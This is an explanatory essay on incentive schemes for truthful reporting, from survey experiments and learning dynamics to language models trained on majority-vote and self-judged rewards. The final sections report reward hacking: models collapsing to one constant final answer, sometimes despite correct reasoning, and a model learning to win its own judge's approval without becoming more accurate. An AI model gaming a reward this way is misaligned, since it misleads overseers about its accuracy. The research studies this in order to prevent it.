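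Lehmann's conclusion that the statement "robustly improves the accuracy of reports" is too strong, given these null results and the large bias that remained in Barrage and Lee's experiment. Many of the clearest improvements came where people had a reason to misreport, such as a bonus for exaggerating or a free chance to look generous. If most people already answer honestly, there is little misreporting for the statement to correct.

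### Whether people understand the rule

Lehmann blames the shortage of real tests on the complexity of the rules. He argues that an incentive cannot guide people who do not understand it, unless they learn it from repeated payments. *Eliciting health beliefs* (2026) similarly criticizes the truth serum because having to predict other people's answers increases the mental effort and makes the method less transparent.

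Simpler rules can confuse people too. Lehmann notes that peer betting lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the pandemic survey. Choice-matching was designed to be more intuitive than the truth serum. A person's answer to an uncheckable question places her in a group, and her reward depends partly on how the rest of the group answer a second question. This rule also lowered participants' ratings of their understanding in a Warsaw survey by Ewa Zawojska and Michał Krawczyk (2022).

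The Warsaw survey paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their donations to reforestation. The payment rule assumes that people expect the two to go together, but only 54% of participants did, and 25% expected the opposite. Explaining the arithmetic better would not have changed those expectations.

Misunderstanding can also make a rule look better than it is. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) compared a normal prediction market with one that paid traders according to its own closing price, so they could have made money by agreeing on any price. The two markets were equally accurate. But Lehmann points out that very few participants passed the comprehension check, and suggests they may not have realised how the markets differed.

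A field experiment in India suggests that simple schemes can work when people have a real motive to lie. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked small business owners which of their neighbours would make the best use of a cash grant. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, the sample was 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods of Amravati, Maharashtra.

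The researchers gave out grants and measured what people earned from them, so they could check the rankings. The average return was 9.4% a month, but an estimated 24% to 30% for people the community ranked in the top third. The neighbours therefore knew a great deal, but they distorted their answers when these could affect who got money, for example to help family and friends.

Hussam and colleagues found that two measures could reduce this favouritism. One was to let other participants hear each report, so that a respondent who praised her brother did so in front of people who knew him. The other was a small payment for reports that matched the community's consensus. Respondents can understand both measures without a formula. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* (Masetto and Ubfal, 2023) reanalysed the data in several other ways and reached the same results.

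Having neighbours listen puts a respondent's reputation at stake even if she earns nothing for her answer, so its success is little evidence about payment rules. Paying for consensus is a form of output agreement, with the usual weakness that someone who knows of an overlooked talent earns more by naming the obvious candidate. The payments may still have helped because people favour different relatives, so real ability is one of the few things they can all agree on.

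### When more information makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people reported less truthfully when they knew exactly how the binarized scoring rule would pay them. This is a good payment rule that economists often use when they can check the outcome.

Participants saw a red urn and a blue urn, and learned the probability that a random draw would select the red one. They then had to report this probability, so the right answer was on the screen. Their chance of winning $8 depended on their report, q. It was 1 − (1 − q)² if the draw selected the red urn and 1 − q² if it selected the blue one. Everyone read, correctly, that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning.

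| What participants learned about the payments | Reports that differed from the stated probability |
|---|---|
| Truth-pays statement only | 21.7% |
| Statement and a verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% |
| Statement, description and exact chances of winning | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

Exact numbers nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Another group started with the statement alone and saw after each round the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from about 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Yet people with the exact numbers were more likely to say they understood how their pay worked (80%, against 72% with the statement alone).

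An example shows why this happened. Suppose the urn has an 80% chance of being red. Someone who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if it is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, or 84% overall. If she reports 70%, those chances become 91% and 51%, and her overall chance falls only to 83%. This small shift towards 50% gives her a better chance if the urn is blue and barely lowers her overall chance, and many participants did move their reports in that direction. The calculator removed this bias, but many reports remained false.

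The lesson applies only partly to label-free elicitation. Danz and colleagues knew which urn the draw had selected, and each participant's chance of winning depended only on her own report and that urn. Honesty was the best choice whatever others did, and nobody could gain by coordinating. Their results therefore do not explain why candy players settled on always saying M. Under a label-free rule, full information may do further harm by showing people which uninformative equilibrium pays best.

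The danger of weak incentives does carry over. In the urn experiment, a participant who reported 0.7 instead of 0.8 gave up about one percent of her chance of winning. Under the clown's original table, a kid who holds M and says G while the others are honest gives up more than a quarter of her expected payment. The incentive in the four-player table, only two cents for honesty, was much closer to the one in the urn experiment.

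Peer betting also shows that full information about payments need not lead people to misreport. Its participants knew every payment and still mostly reported what they had seen, perhaps because they had only two answers to choose from and could not misreport slightly. Danz and colleagues recommend asking for less precise answers, so that the reward for the right one can be larger and more obvious. They are uneasy about simply hiding the numbers, even though the bare statement produced the most accurate reports. Participants in that group could ask for the details of the payment rule at the end, and only one of 60 did.

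### A promise that may be false

In the urn experiment, the truth-pays statement was true. It may be false under a label-free rule, because honesty is sure to pay only if other people are honest and the rule's assumptions hold. Lehmann considers the statement potentially deceptive and warns that people who discover this may stop trusting researchers' instructions. He cites Zhou and colleagues (2019), who used the truth serum to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. An expert who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 26% to 50% would have received a negative score, while one who predicted a rise of 11% to 25%, or of more than 50%, would have received a high positive score.

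Respondents often doubt that others are honest. In *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, Van de Schoot and colleagues (2021) used the truth serum to ask researchers about gift authorship (listing someone as an author who did not earn it). Respondents expected that 40% of their colleagues had done it and that only 42% of those would admit it.

The statement can still be true when others lie. Suppose that only 42% of kids who hold M admit it, the rest say G, and everyone allows for this in their predictions. A kid who holds M still expects an information score of about +0.12 for saying M and −0.06 for saying G. A kid who holds G expects +0.04 for saying G and −0.37 for saying M. Both kids still expect a higher score for telling the truth, because each kid's own candy remains evidence about what the others will report.

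Lying does more harm when people don't foresee it. Suppose half the kids who have G say they have M, while everyone predicts honest reports. M is then surprisingly common at both types of house, so every kid does better by saying M, which scores +0.47 at a type A house and +0.54 at a type B house.

Weaver and Prelec's first experiment also showed this. One group earned a bonus for claiming items and was asked to answer honestly, but was not told that honesty would pay. The truth serum did not determine this group's pay. If it had, it would have rewarded exaggeration, because claiming an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average and denying it +0.08. In the group that received the bonus and was also told that honesty would pay, claiming an invented item scored −0.93 and denying it +0.27, so what they were told was true, at least partly because people believed it.

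A credible statement that truth pays can give everyone a reason to expect honesty from the others, which a payment rule alone may not do. This is a better defence of such statements than the fact that they often improve answers. A designer could make the claim accurate by saying that honesty pays best if most other people are honest, although that wording might remind people that the others could be lying.

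The defence works only if the payments keep supporting the claim that honesty earns the most. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, participants who doubted the claim could see after each item that exaggerating cost them money. But a candy player who holds G, and whose partners say M every round, can see on her screen that lying pays five times as much as honesty. If the experimenters had told her the same thing, she would have known within a few rounds that it was false.

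## Whether learning algorithms converge on truth

A player in the candy game whose partners keep saying M can learn to say it too by noticing which claims have earned more and making them more often, without knowing any game theory. Theorems about truthful equilibria don't model this learning, so they cannot show where a group that doesn't start out honest will end up.

To study whether learning agents come to report truthfully, theorists assume a rule for how agents adjust their strategies, pick a starting point and calculate which strategies the group ends up using. The result depends on the payment rule, the adjustment rule, the starting point and the strategies the agents can try.

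### Honest kids and kids who always say M

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, describes a very large population in which each member uses one strategy and meets others at random. Strategies that earn more than the average gain followers, and strategies that earn less lose them. If xₖ is the share of the population that uses strategy k, then:

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ × (payoff of strategy k − average payoff)

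Suppose that the kids know only two strategies, honesty and always saying M. Their average payments depend on whom they meet:

| | Clown's table, honest partner | Clown's table, partner always says M | Correlated Agreement, honest partner | Correlated Agreement, partner always says M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest kid** | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.125 | 0 |
| **Kid who always says M** | 0.73 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |

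Let x be the share of kids who are honest. Under the clown's table, an honest kid averages 0.91x + 0.84(1 − x), and a kid who always says M averages 0.73x + 1.50(1 − x). Honesty earns more when 0.18x > 0.66(1 − x), so x must exceed 0.66/0.84, or about 79%.

If 80% of the kids start out honest, honest kids earn slightly more (0.896 against 0.884) and honesty eventually takes over. At 70%, they earn less (0.889 against 0.961) and honesty dies out. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, covers only the top fifth of the range of starting shares.

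The candy experiment roughly fits this picture. Only 16% of players started out honest under the original table, and nearly half of the games ended with everyone saying M. Under the symmetric table, which paid the same for any match, the model's threshold for honesty is 75% against always saying M and 85% against always saying G. Gao and colleagues found that nearly all the honest players who switched under that table switched to G. However, each player faced the same two or three partners throughout, which is very different from a large population that meets at random.

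Correlated Agreement, which subtracts agreement between different houses, removes the threshold. An honest kid earns 0.125x and a kid who always says M earns nothing, so any honest minority grows. It grows slowly at first because honest kids earn something only when they meet each other. A population that starts with 1% honest kids takes about ten times as long to become half honest as one that starts with 10%.

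Kids who swap the labels complicate this result. If a share t of the kids are honest, a share s swap, and the rest always say M, the average scores are:

- honest: 0.125 × (t − s)
- swapping: −0.125 × (t − s)
- always M: 0

Whichever of the two informative groups, honest reporters or swappers, is larger at the start eventually includes everyone. If 10% are honest, 11% swap and 79% always say M, every kid ends up swapping. If the starting shares are random, everyone ends up swapping half the time. Among people, honest reporters probably far outnumber swappers at the start, but a learning algorithm that chooses between 0 and 1 may be no more likely to start with honest reporting than with swapping.

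The threshold returns when the kids can use a shared signal that takes little effort to observe. If the other kids base their reports on the pumpkins on the porches, as in the earlier example, they score 0.5 with one another and nothing with an honest kid. Honesty then spreads only if 0.125x exceeds 0.5(1 − x), so more than 80% of the kids have to start out honest. That threshold is slightly higher than the one under the clown's original table.

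### Simulations based on course grades

Shnayder and colleagues used replicator dynamics to compare seven payment rules, first in invented examples and then with models of real grading. In one example with two possible answers, output agreement could lead everyone to give the same answer even when more than half of the population started out honest. Under Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's original peer prediction method, too, only a small range of starting populations converged on truthful reporting.

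A four-player payment rule that removes the unanimous equilibria did little better, because the population still moved very close to unanimity. When people played the candy game under this kind of payment table, more than half reported almost at random, so the model poorly predicts what people do when a table confuses them.

With two possible answers and positively correlated signals, the population converged on truthful reporting from every mixed starting point under Correlated Agreement. It did the same under a logarithmic version of the Peer Truth Serum, which compares how common an answer is among peers on the same task with how common it is overall. That result requires a very large number of peers on each task. With 16 peers, the population could still converge on giving the same answer regardless of signal if enough of its members already did so. In online courses, only three to five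 students usually grade each piece of work.

In an example with three grades, where the lowest two often occurred together, a rule that rewarded only exact matches led almost every population to merge those two grades in their reports. Under Correlated Agreement, merging them earned exactly the same reward as reporting honestly.

For the main comparison, Shnayder and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each of the 104 course questions in their peer-assessment data. On a question with three grades, the simulated students could be honest, always give the same grade, merge two neighbouring grades, or shift every grade up or down by one. For each question and payment rule, the researchers drew 100 random starting mixtures of these strategies and counted how many ended with everyone honest.

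The researchers charted these counts but did not give percentages. Correlated Agreement and the Peer Truth Serum with unlimited peers did best. The Peer Truth Serum with three peers did worse, even though it faced fewer competing strategies. Results for the exact-match rule varied widely between questions, and truthful reporting often lost under the two older methods.

Several modelling choices favoured truthful reporting. The researchers left out relabelling, and no simulated student could grade by length. They also broke ties towards honesty by subtracting a tiny amount from the payoffs of dishonest strategies that still used the signal. This must matter for Correlated Agreement, which could distinguish all the grades in only about half of the questions. In some of the others, the tie-break rather than the payment probably led the population to report truthfully.

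The simulations also assumed that reading takes no effort, although even a small effort can make an honest minority shrink. The comparison is therefore good evidence that some rules resist constant reports better than others, but it does not show how often real students would end up reporting honestly. Shnayder and colleagues call for tests with real people.

### Learning without regret

Replicator dynamics describes a whole population. Researchers often judge a single learner by its regret. To calculate regret, they take the most that any one fixed strategy would have earned over the rounds played so far, against the same reports from the learner's partner, and subtract what the learner actually earned. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

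A player with low regret has not missed an obviously better strategy, but she may still be dishonest. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) describes Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's proof that players who follow a certain regret-minimising procedure approach a correlated equilibrium in the long run. This is a pattern of joint play in which nobody would gain by ignoring a mediator's private advice. Every uninformative equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't show that players will converge on truthful reporting.

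The problem occurs under Correlated Agreement. If Alice and Bob both always say M, each earns nothing, but every other strategy would have earned nothing too, so their regret is always exactly zero.

Feng and colleagues prove more generally that for any payment rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds, there are two no-regret algorithms that never use their signals when paired with each other. In one version of the proof, each kid ignores their real candy, draws an imaginary one with the same probabilities as the real one, and learns which strategy works best for the imaginary candies. Bob's reports contain no information about Alice's real candy, so using it would not have earned her more.

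Even an algorithm that has no regret in the long run can fail to converge on honesty, so the problem isn't limited to algorithms that were arguably built to fail, such as one that always says M and arguably isn't learning at all. For example, a kid could say M until some other strategy would have earned her at least ten points more, then switch to a standard no-regret algorithm. She would have no regret in the long run against any partner, yet two such kids would say M forever. If both kids do settle on honesty under a rule that makes it the highest-scoring equilibrium, neither has regret, so having no regret is necessary for this kind of convergence but not sufficient.

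### Learners that follow accumulated payoffs

Feng and colleagues get a positive result by restricting how the agents learn. In their model, each kid keeps four running totals: what honesty, swapping, always saying M and always saying G would have earned her so far. She then picks a strategy at random, with probabilities that depend only on the totals. The formula for the probabilities must meet three conditions:

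- It treats the four strategies alike apart from their totals.
- A strategy with a higher total is at least as likely to be picked.
- As one strategy's lead grows without limit, the probability of picking it approaches one.

A well-known member of this family is the multiplicative weights algorithm, also called Hedge, which picks each strategy with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is that strategy's total and β is a fixed learning rate. Another is "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to each total and picks the highest. A step-by-step version of replicator dynamics also belongs to the family when the payment rule is Correlated Agreement. The family is not a subset of the no-regret algorithms, because some members have regret in other games.

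Feng and colleagues' theorem covers two agents and two possible signals. At each house, a kid gains a point if her report matches her partner's and loses one if it matches what her partner said at the previous house. Eventually, either both kids report honestly or both report the opposite of what they see, and Feng and colleagues count either outcome as success.

The proof compares the total points each strategy would have earned Alice. At any house, honesty would have earned her 1, 0 or −1, and swapping would have earned the opposite. Always saying M would have gained a point each time Bob switched from G to M and lost one each time he switched back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The same is true of always saying G. Alice's choices therefore depend almost entirely on the total for honesty. If it is large and positive, she is nearly always honest, and if it is large and negative, she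 nearly always swaps.

Suppose first that Alice's total strongly favours honesty while Bob's strongly favours swapping. With the candy numbers, the strategy each prefers loses an average of 0.125 points per house. Their totals therefore drift back towards zero, and Alice and Bob are certain to leave this state eventually.

Once they have left it, a lucky run of candies and choices can push both totals far in the same direction. The constant strategies cannot prevent this, because honesty or swapping, whichever has the better total, always has at least a one-in-four chance of being picked. The chance of a lucky run never falls below a fixed positive number, so one must eventually happen.

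After that, their shared strategy earns each of them 0.125 points per house on average, and its lead tends to grow. Bad luck can still wipe out the lead and restart the process, but this becomes less likely as the lead grows.

None of this shows that convergence is fast. With the candy numbers, the proof's lower bound on the chance of a lucky run, which spans more than 16,000 houses, is below one in 10^31,000. The real chance must be far higher, since the proof only requires a bound above zero, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long the kids would take to converge.

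Feng and colleagues revised the theorem in November 2026 after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with their 2022 version. The three conditions make the probability of picking the shared strategy approach one, but a kid could still stray from it infinitely often. This would happen if her chance of straying were one divided by the lead and the lead grew steadily. The revision therefore requires the chance to fall faster than that. Hedge meets this condition, as does "follow the perturbed leader" with bounded noise.

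Honesty and swapping should also be equally likely outcomes if all the totals start at zero, because the payments and the learning rule are the same for both. A designer who wants honest labels must either give honesty a higher starting total or have outside information.

The paper's simulations add little support. Feng and colleagues ran each algorithm 400 times for 800 rounds and measured how early the two agents settled on the same strategy, which could have been always saying M. According to the revision, the code also drew signals from a distribution that breaks the theorem's assumptions. The evidence for convergence to honesty or swapping therefore rests on the proof, which does not cover more than two signals or algorithms whose exploration changes over time. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) gives a separate convergence theorem for language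 models under determinant-based rewards.

### Graders who choose their own threshold

These results assume that a grader's judgment is either "pass" or "fail". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens over time in the threshold model described earlier, where a grader passes an essay if her impression of it is high enough. In the paper's main example, the impression is the essay's quality plus personal noise, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Since half of the variance in impressions is noise, a grader whose impression is x expects her colleague's to be x/2.

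Suppose the board uses output agreement and announces a threshold of 0.1. If graders could see only whether an essay was above or below the threshold, honesty would be an equilibrium, since they would expect their colleague to agree with probability 0.64 after a "pass" and 0.69 after a "fail". But a grader with an impression of 0.11 thinks her colleague will pass the essay with probability 0.48, so she is more likely to match her colleague by failing it. If her colleague uses a threshold of 0.1, her best reply is to use 0.2.

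Frongillo and colleagues assume that a few graders adjust at a time, so the common threshold drifts towards the best reply. The best reply is always twice the current threshold, so a threshold that starts above zero keeps rising until everyone fails every essay, and one that starts slightly below zero keeps falling until everyone passes every essay. A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but the smallest error moves the graders away from it.

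This result is worse for output agreement than the one Shnayder and colleagues found, because graders no longer have to jump from honesty to a constant report. Each can move her threshold a little, and each move gives the others a reason to move further. Output agreement does better when essays are either very good or very bad and graders can easily tell which, because a threshold between the two groups can then be stable.

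With only two possible reports, Correlated Agreement reverses the drift. Suppose the board wants 90% of essays to pass, which means a threshold of about −1.81. When an essay barely deserves to pass, its grader thinks there is a 23% chance that her colleague will fail it. The usual failure rate is 10%, so writing "fail" earns her 0.23 − 0.10 = 0.13 on average, and writing "pass" loses her the same amount. She therefore fails the essay, and her best response is a much stricter threshold, at which only 63% of essays pass.

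As more graders adjust, the threshold moves from any finite starting point to zero, where half of the essays pass. The graders avoid the uninformative equilibria, and their marks still carry information about quality. But "pass" no longer means what the board intended, and many of the marks are wrong by the announced standard.

In the same example, the determinant-based rule and a version of the Bayesian truth serum for small groups have the same stable threshold. If the essays fall into at least three distinct groups and the graders' impressions are precise, there can be two stable thresholds, one in each gap between groups, and the board can start the graders near the one it prefers. But the board can't control how the essays are distributed, and it may not know the distribution.

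Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking graders for a finer grade than the board needs and converting it to pass or fail afterwards. In one version, graders use a four-point scale and Correlated Agreement counts neighbouring grades as a match. In simulations of the main example, the stable thresholds were about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The board could choose any of these as its pass mark, which would pass about 70%, 50% or 30% of the essays. A board that wanted to pass 90% could not do so with this scale.

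## Language models trained on majority agreement

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with a reward that amounts to output agreement. Researchers usually train a model on maths problems by checking its final answers against an answer key and making the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. Without an answer key, they can check against the model's own most common answer instead. These experiments apply output agreement to learners far more complex than the algorithms in the theorems. The researchers kept an answer key out of the training and used it to measure how accuracy changed.

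### How the reward works

The method of Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeats four steps:

1. The model answers the same question many times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers can differ.
2. A program reads the final answer from each attempt and finds the most common one.
3. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't.
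4. An update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose eight attempts give the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 20 once. Each "12" earns a reward of 1 and the other attempts earn 0, so the average reward is 0.625. In a typical version, the update compares each reward with this average, so it pushes each "12" up with a weight of 0.375 and each of the other attempts down with a weight of 0.625. If the right answer is 15, the update pushes the model toward a wrong answer. If all eight attempts say 12, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect.

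Training on majority agreement is output agreement with samples from one model as the players, except that each sample must match the group's most common answer instead of one random partner's. The reward depends only on the samples' answers, and every sample earns 1 when they all agree. A model can therefore earn the full reward by solving every problem, by repeating the same mistake whenever it sees a given problem, or by giving one answer to all problems.

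On a single question, the reward favours whatever the model already tends to say. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate the most that one vote could change. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β set the penalty for moving away from the current model. The new probability is then at most:

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

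A full update toward the majority answer multiplies that answer's odds by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84% over three votes. Actual training updates move the odds only part of that distance, but if the same answer keeps winning, the model eventually gives it every time, whether or not it is right.

The answer that a model favours at the start of training doesn't always win. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines multiple-choice questions on which two answers start with similar probabilities. In a simulated example with eight attempts per vote, the answer that started slightly behind won 30% of the time, through luck in the first few votes. In the question sets used for 300 steps of training, an answer reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other answer later overtook it on any of them.

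A wrong majority answer can therefore persist. In an audit on the maths benchmark MATH500, *TRUER* (2026) found that 82% of reward errors in the last part of training were rewards for wrong answers. The rest were failures to reward correct answers.

### Collapse to one answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, on three sets of problems. At each training step, the model attempted each of 16 problems 32 times. Its best score on competition problems from outside the training sets was about twice its original score. On two of the training sets, it did about as well as a version trained with the answer key.

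On the third set, DAPO (17,398 problems), test accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, at about the same time as the reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model answered 1 to every problem, along with a few incoherent words or symbols. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal under the reward, since identical answers earn the maximum whatever the question. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

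In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller general-purpose model they trained on science problems. The model improved at first and collapsed after 500 steps. They print two of its attempts from step 846. In one, the question was how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, and the model's reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams. In the other, the question was how fast a wheel could turn against friction, and the reasoning reached the correct formula. Both attempts then gave 0 as the final answer, and both earned the full reward because all the other attempts gave 0 too.

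These two attempts closely match an uninformative equilibrium. An attempt's signal is the result its reasoning reaches, and its report is its final answer. The two signals were different and both correct, but both reports were 0. Since every other attempt reported 0, reporting 68.4 grams would have earned nothing, so 0 was the best reply. Candy players who held G but said M because their partners always said M were in the same position.

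The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues is a slightly different case because it had stopped working on the problems and gave answers that didn't depend on them.

Two printed attempts are weak evidence that reasoning generally survives the collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically by tracking how far training moved a model's final answers and reasoning from the original model's. Under majority voting, the final answers changed sharply, while the reasoning changed much more slowly.

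Ye and colleagues then stopped the updates from acting directly on the final answer, while still using that answer to calculate the reward. Training stayed stable even over ten passes through the problems, and the collapse returned when they removed the block. Letting a quarter of the usual reward signal reach the final answer was still safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse. Apparently, the model could increase its reward most easily by changing its final answers rather than its reasoning.

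### Why majority votes often work

Training on majority votes can work surprisingly well before any collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority answers could hardly have improved this much if training only strengthened the answer that was already most common for each question.

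Their explanation is that training on a question has little effect on the model's answer to that question. Each training step sums the updates from many questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

The effect of wrong votes depends on whether they push the parameters in the same direction across questions. When changes share a direction, their total grows in proportion to the number of questions. Unrelated changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 64 questions to 256 quadruples the shared part but only doubles the unrelated part. If correct votes share a direction and wrong votes don't, the update from a large enough batch will mostly follow the correct ones.

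Wilson and colleagues tested this by calculating the updates that majority voting and an answer key would each produce from the same attempts. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error, on five models from two families. They also deliberately added errors to the answer-key rewards of one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the table, 1 means the same direction as the correct update, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative number means a partly opposite one. The values are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.

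| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Direction compared with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Answer key with random errors | 31% | 1.04 |
| Answer key with errors based on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Answer key with errors based on length | 31% | −0.13 |

To create errors based on length, the researchers withheld rewards from the longest correct attempts and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. These errors ruined training because they followed a shared feature, while the same share of random errors did no harm. The damage was much like that caused by graders who marked essays by length.

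Training on majority votes even corrected some wrong majorities. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After 20 training steps, the most common answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training with the answer key still produced a better model than training on majority votes. On MATH500, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key, even though the updates seemed equivalent at each step. Errors at successive steps were slightly correlated, so they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

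These results cover only about 20 training steps on one model, but the collapses came after hundreds of steps. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of majority voting more to bias in the current model than to independent noise, which seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues. Both may be right about different stages of training. Always answering 0 is an error in the same direction on every question, so once that answer begins to win votes, a larger batch no longer cancels the error.

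Training may first reinforce such an answer on hard questions. Suppose 13 of 16 attempts reach 13 different results and the other three give 0. Then 0 wins the vote, and those three attempts are rewarded. On an easy question, where ten attempts agree on the right answer, three attempts that give 0 get no reward. This would fit Shafayat and colleagues' finding that training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse through three full passes.

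### How long the improvement lasts

| Model | Training problems | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO, 17,398 problems | peak at 400 to 600 steps, then collapse | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 12,000 problems | collapse after more than two passes | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 science problems | collapse after 500 steps | Rahman and colleagues |
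| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO, most stable settings | collapse at about 1,000 steps | He and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 problems from DAPO | no collapse in 600 steps | He and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAPO | failure by step 40 | He and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | no collapse during the run | He and colleagues |

The step counts are not directly comparable because a step covers a different number of problems in each experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before it had seen the whole set once. Qwen2.5-3B had gone through its 1,024 problems about 31 times by step 500. A model can therefore collapse without seeing the same problems repeatedly.

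He and colleagues varied the settings of five methods that reward a model for its own confidence or agreement, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The starting model made a large difference. For the last model in the table, which had already been trained on worked-out reasoning, the rewards matched the truth more than 80% of the time throughout the run.

Of the models Rahman and colleagues first tried, majority voting worked only for the one specialised in maths. It also produced large gains in a Llama model after they trained that model on more maths text and on examples of explicit reasoning.

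Training on fewer problems was safer. With 32 or 128 problems, the model's attempts at each problem soon all agreed, and from then on that problem no longer changed the model. With 512 or more, the reward eventually became a poor guide to the truth. He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to them, yet its scores on two separate benchmarks rose. This supports the idea that training on one question can help with others even when its label is wrong.

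An answer key for a few problems can prevent most of the damage. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset with its correct answers, and they could decide when to stop training from accuracy on this sample alone.

They also tried taking the majority answers from a copy of the model that training didn't change. This kept training stable, and performance was about the same as the original method's best. In theory, fixed labels help because an attempt that answers 0 earns a reward only on questions where the label is 0, however many other attempts also answer 0. But fixed labels can still be wrong. Wilson and colleagues also found that such labels, although nearly as accurate as fresh votes, delivered much less of the correct update, which may be a drawback of the more stable method.

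### One model is not a group of players

A game is in equilibrium when no player can gain by switching strategy alone. Strictly speaking, this definition doesn't apply to attempts by one model, because they share all their parameters and have no interests of their own. An update changes all later attempts at once, so one attempt can't switch strategy while the others stay the same.

Training would pull towards common answers whether the attempts came from one model or from separate learners. The update credits each attempt for its own match, given what the other attempts said, and a separate player would have the same incentive. Under output agreement, the players' interests also coincide, because a match rewards both. In either case, if a share p of attempts give some answer, one more attempt that gives it will match a randomly chosen other attempt with probability p.

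But a single model can reach the uninformative outcome far more easily. Candy players each had to settle on M separately, whereas a model's attempts all come from the same parameters and change together. An update on one question can also make the model more likely to answer 0 on thousands of others. Hwang and colleagues found that even on a single question, the shared parameters affect which answer the model settles on. A formula that ignored most of this influence fitted their results only if they set each update to 12 to 40 times its actual size.

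Sharing can also improve accuracy, as when votes on some questions corrected wrong majorities on others. Two separate graders could not correct each other's judgment this way just by being paid for agreement.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from one model. Two graders trained in different places may make different mistakes, but one model's attempts share its misconceptions, so their agreement mainly measures its confidence. The collapse to a constant answer is strong evidence about what the reward favours, but much weaker evidence that separately trained models would coordinate on such an answer. It doesn't bear on whether an agent with its own goals would misreport to earn more.

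### Judges without an answer key

Majority voting needs final answers that a program can compare. Another approach is to have a language model judge each answer without a reference answer, then train on its verdicts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using the same model to write and judge the answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them. Training then made it favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. A separate check against the correct answers measured accuracy but was not used in training.

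After training, the judge accepted 94% of Qwen3-4B's answers to the test questions, up from 72%, but only 20% of the answers were correct, compared with 21% before. The judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, up from 65%. The acceptance rate did not inflate in this way when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, so rewarding the judge's verdicts probably caused the inflation.

Other judges also accepted the new mistakes more often. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though an answer passed only if all three accepted it. Using such a panel as the training reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to give answers that all three accepted.

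The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong, because the gap between the share of accepted answers and the share of correct ones can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When models could reason at length and got 76% to 88% of the answers right, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. In a repetition with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the inflation.

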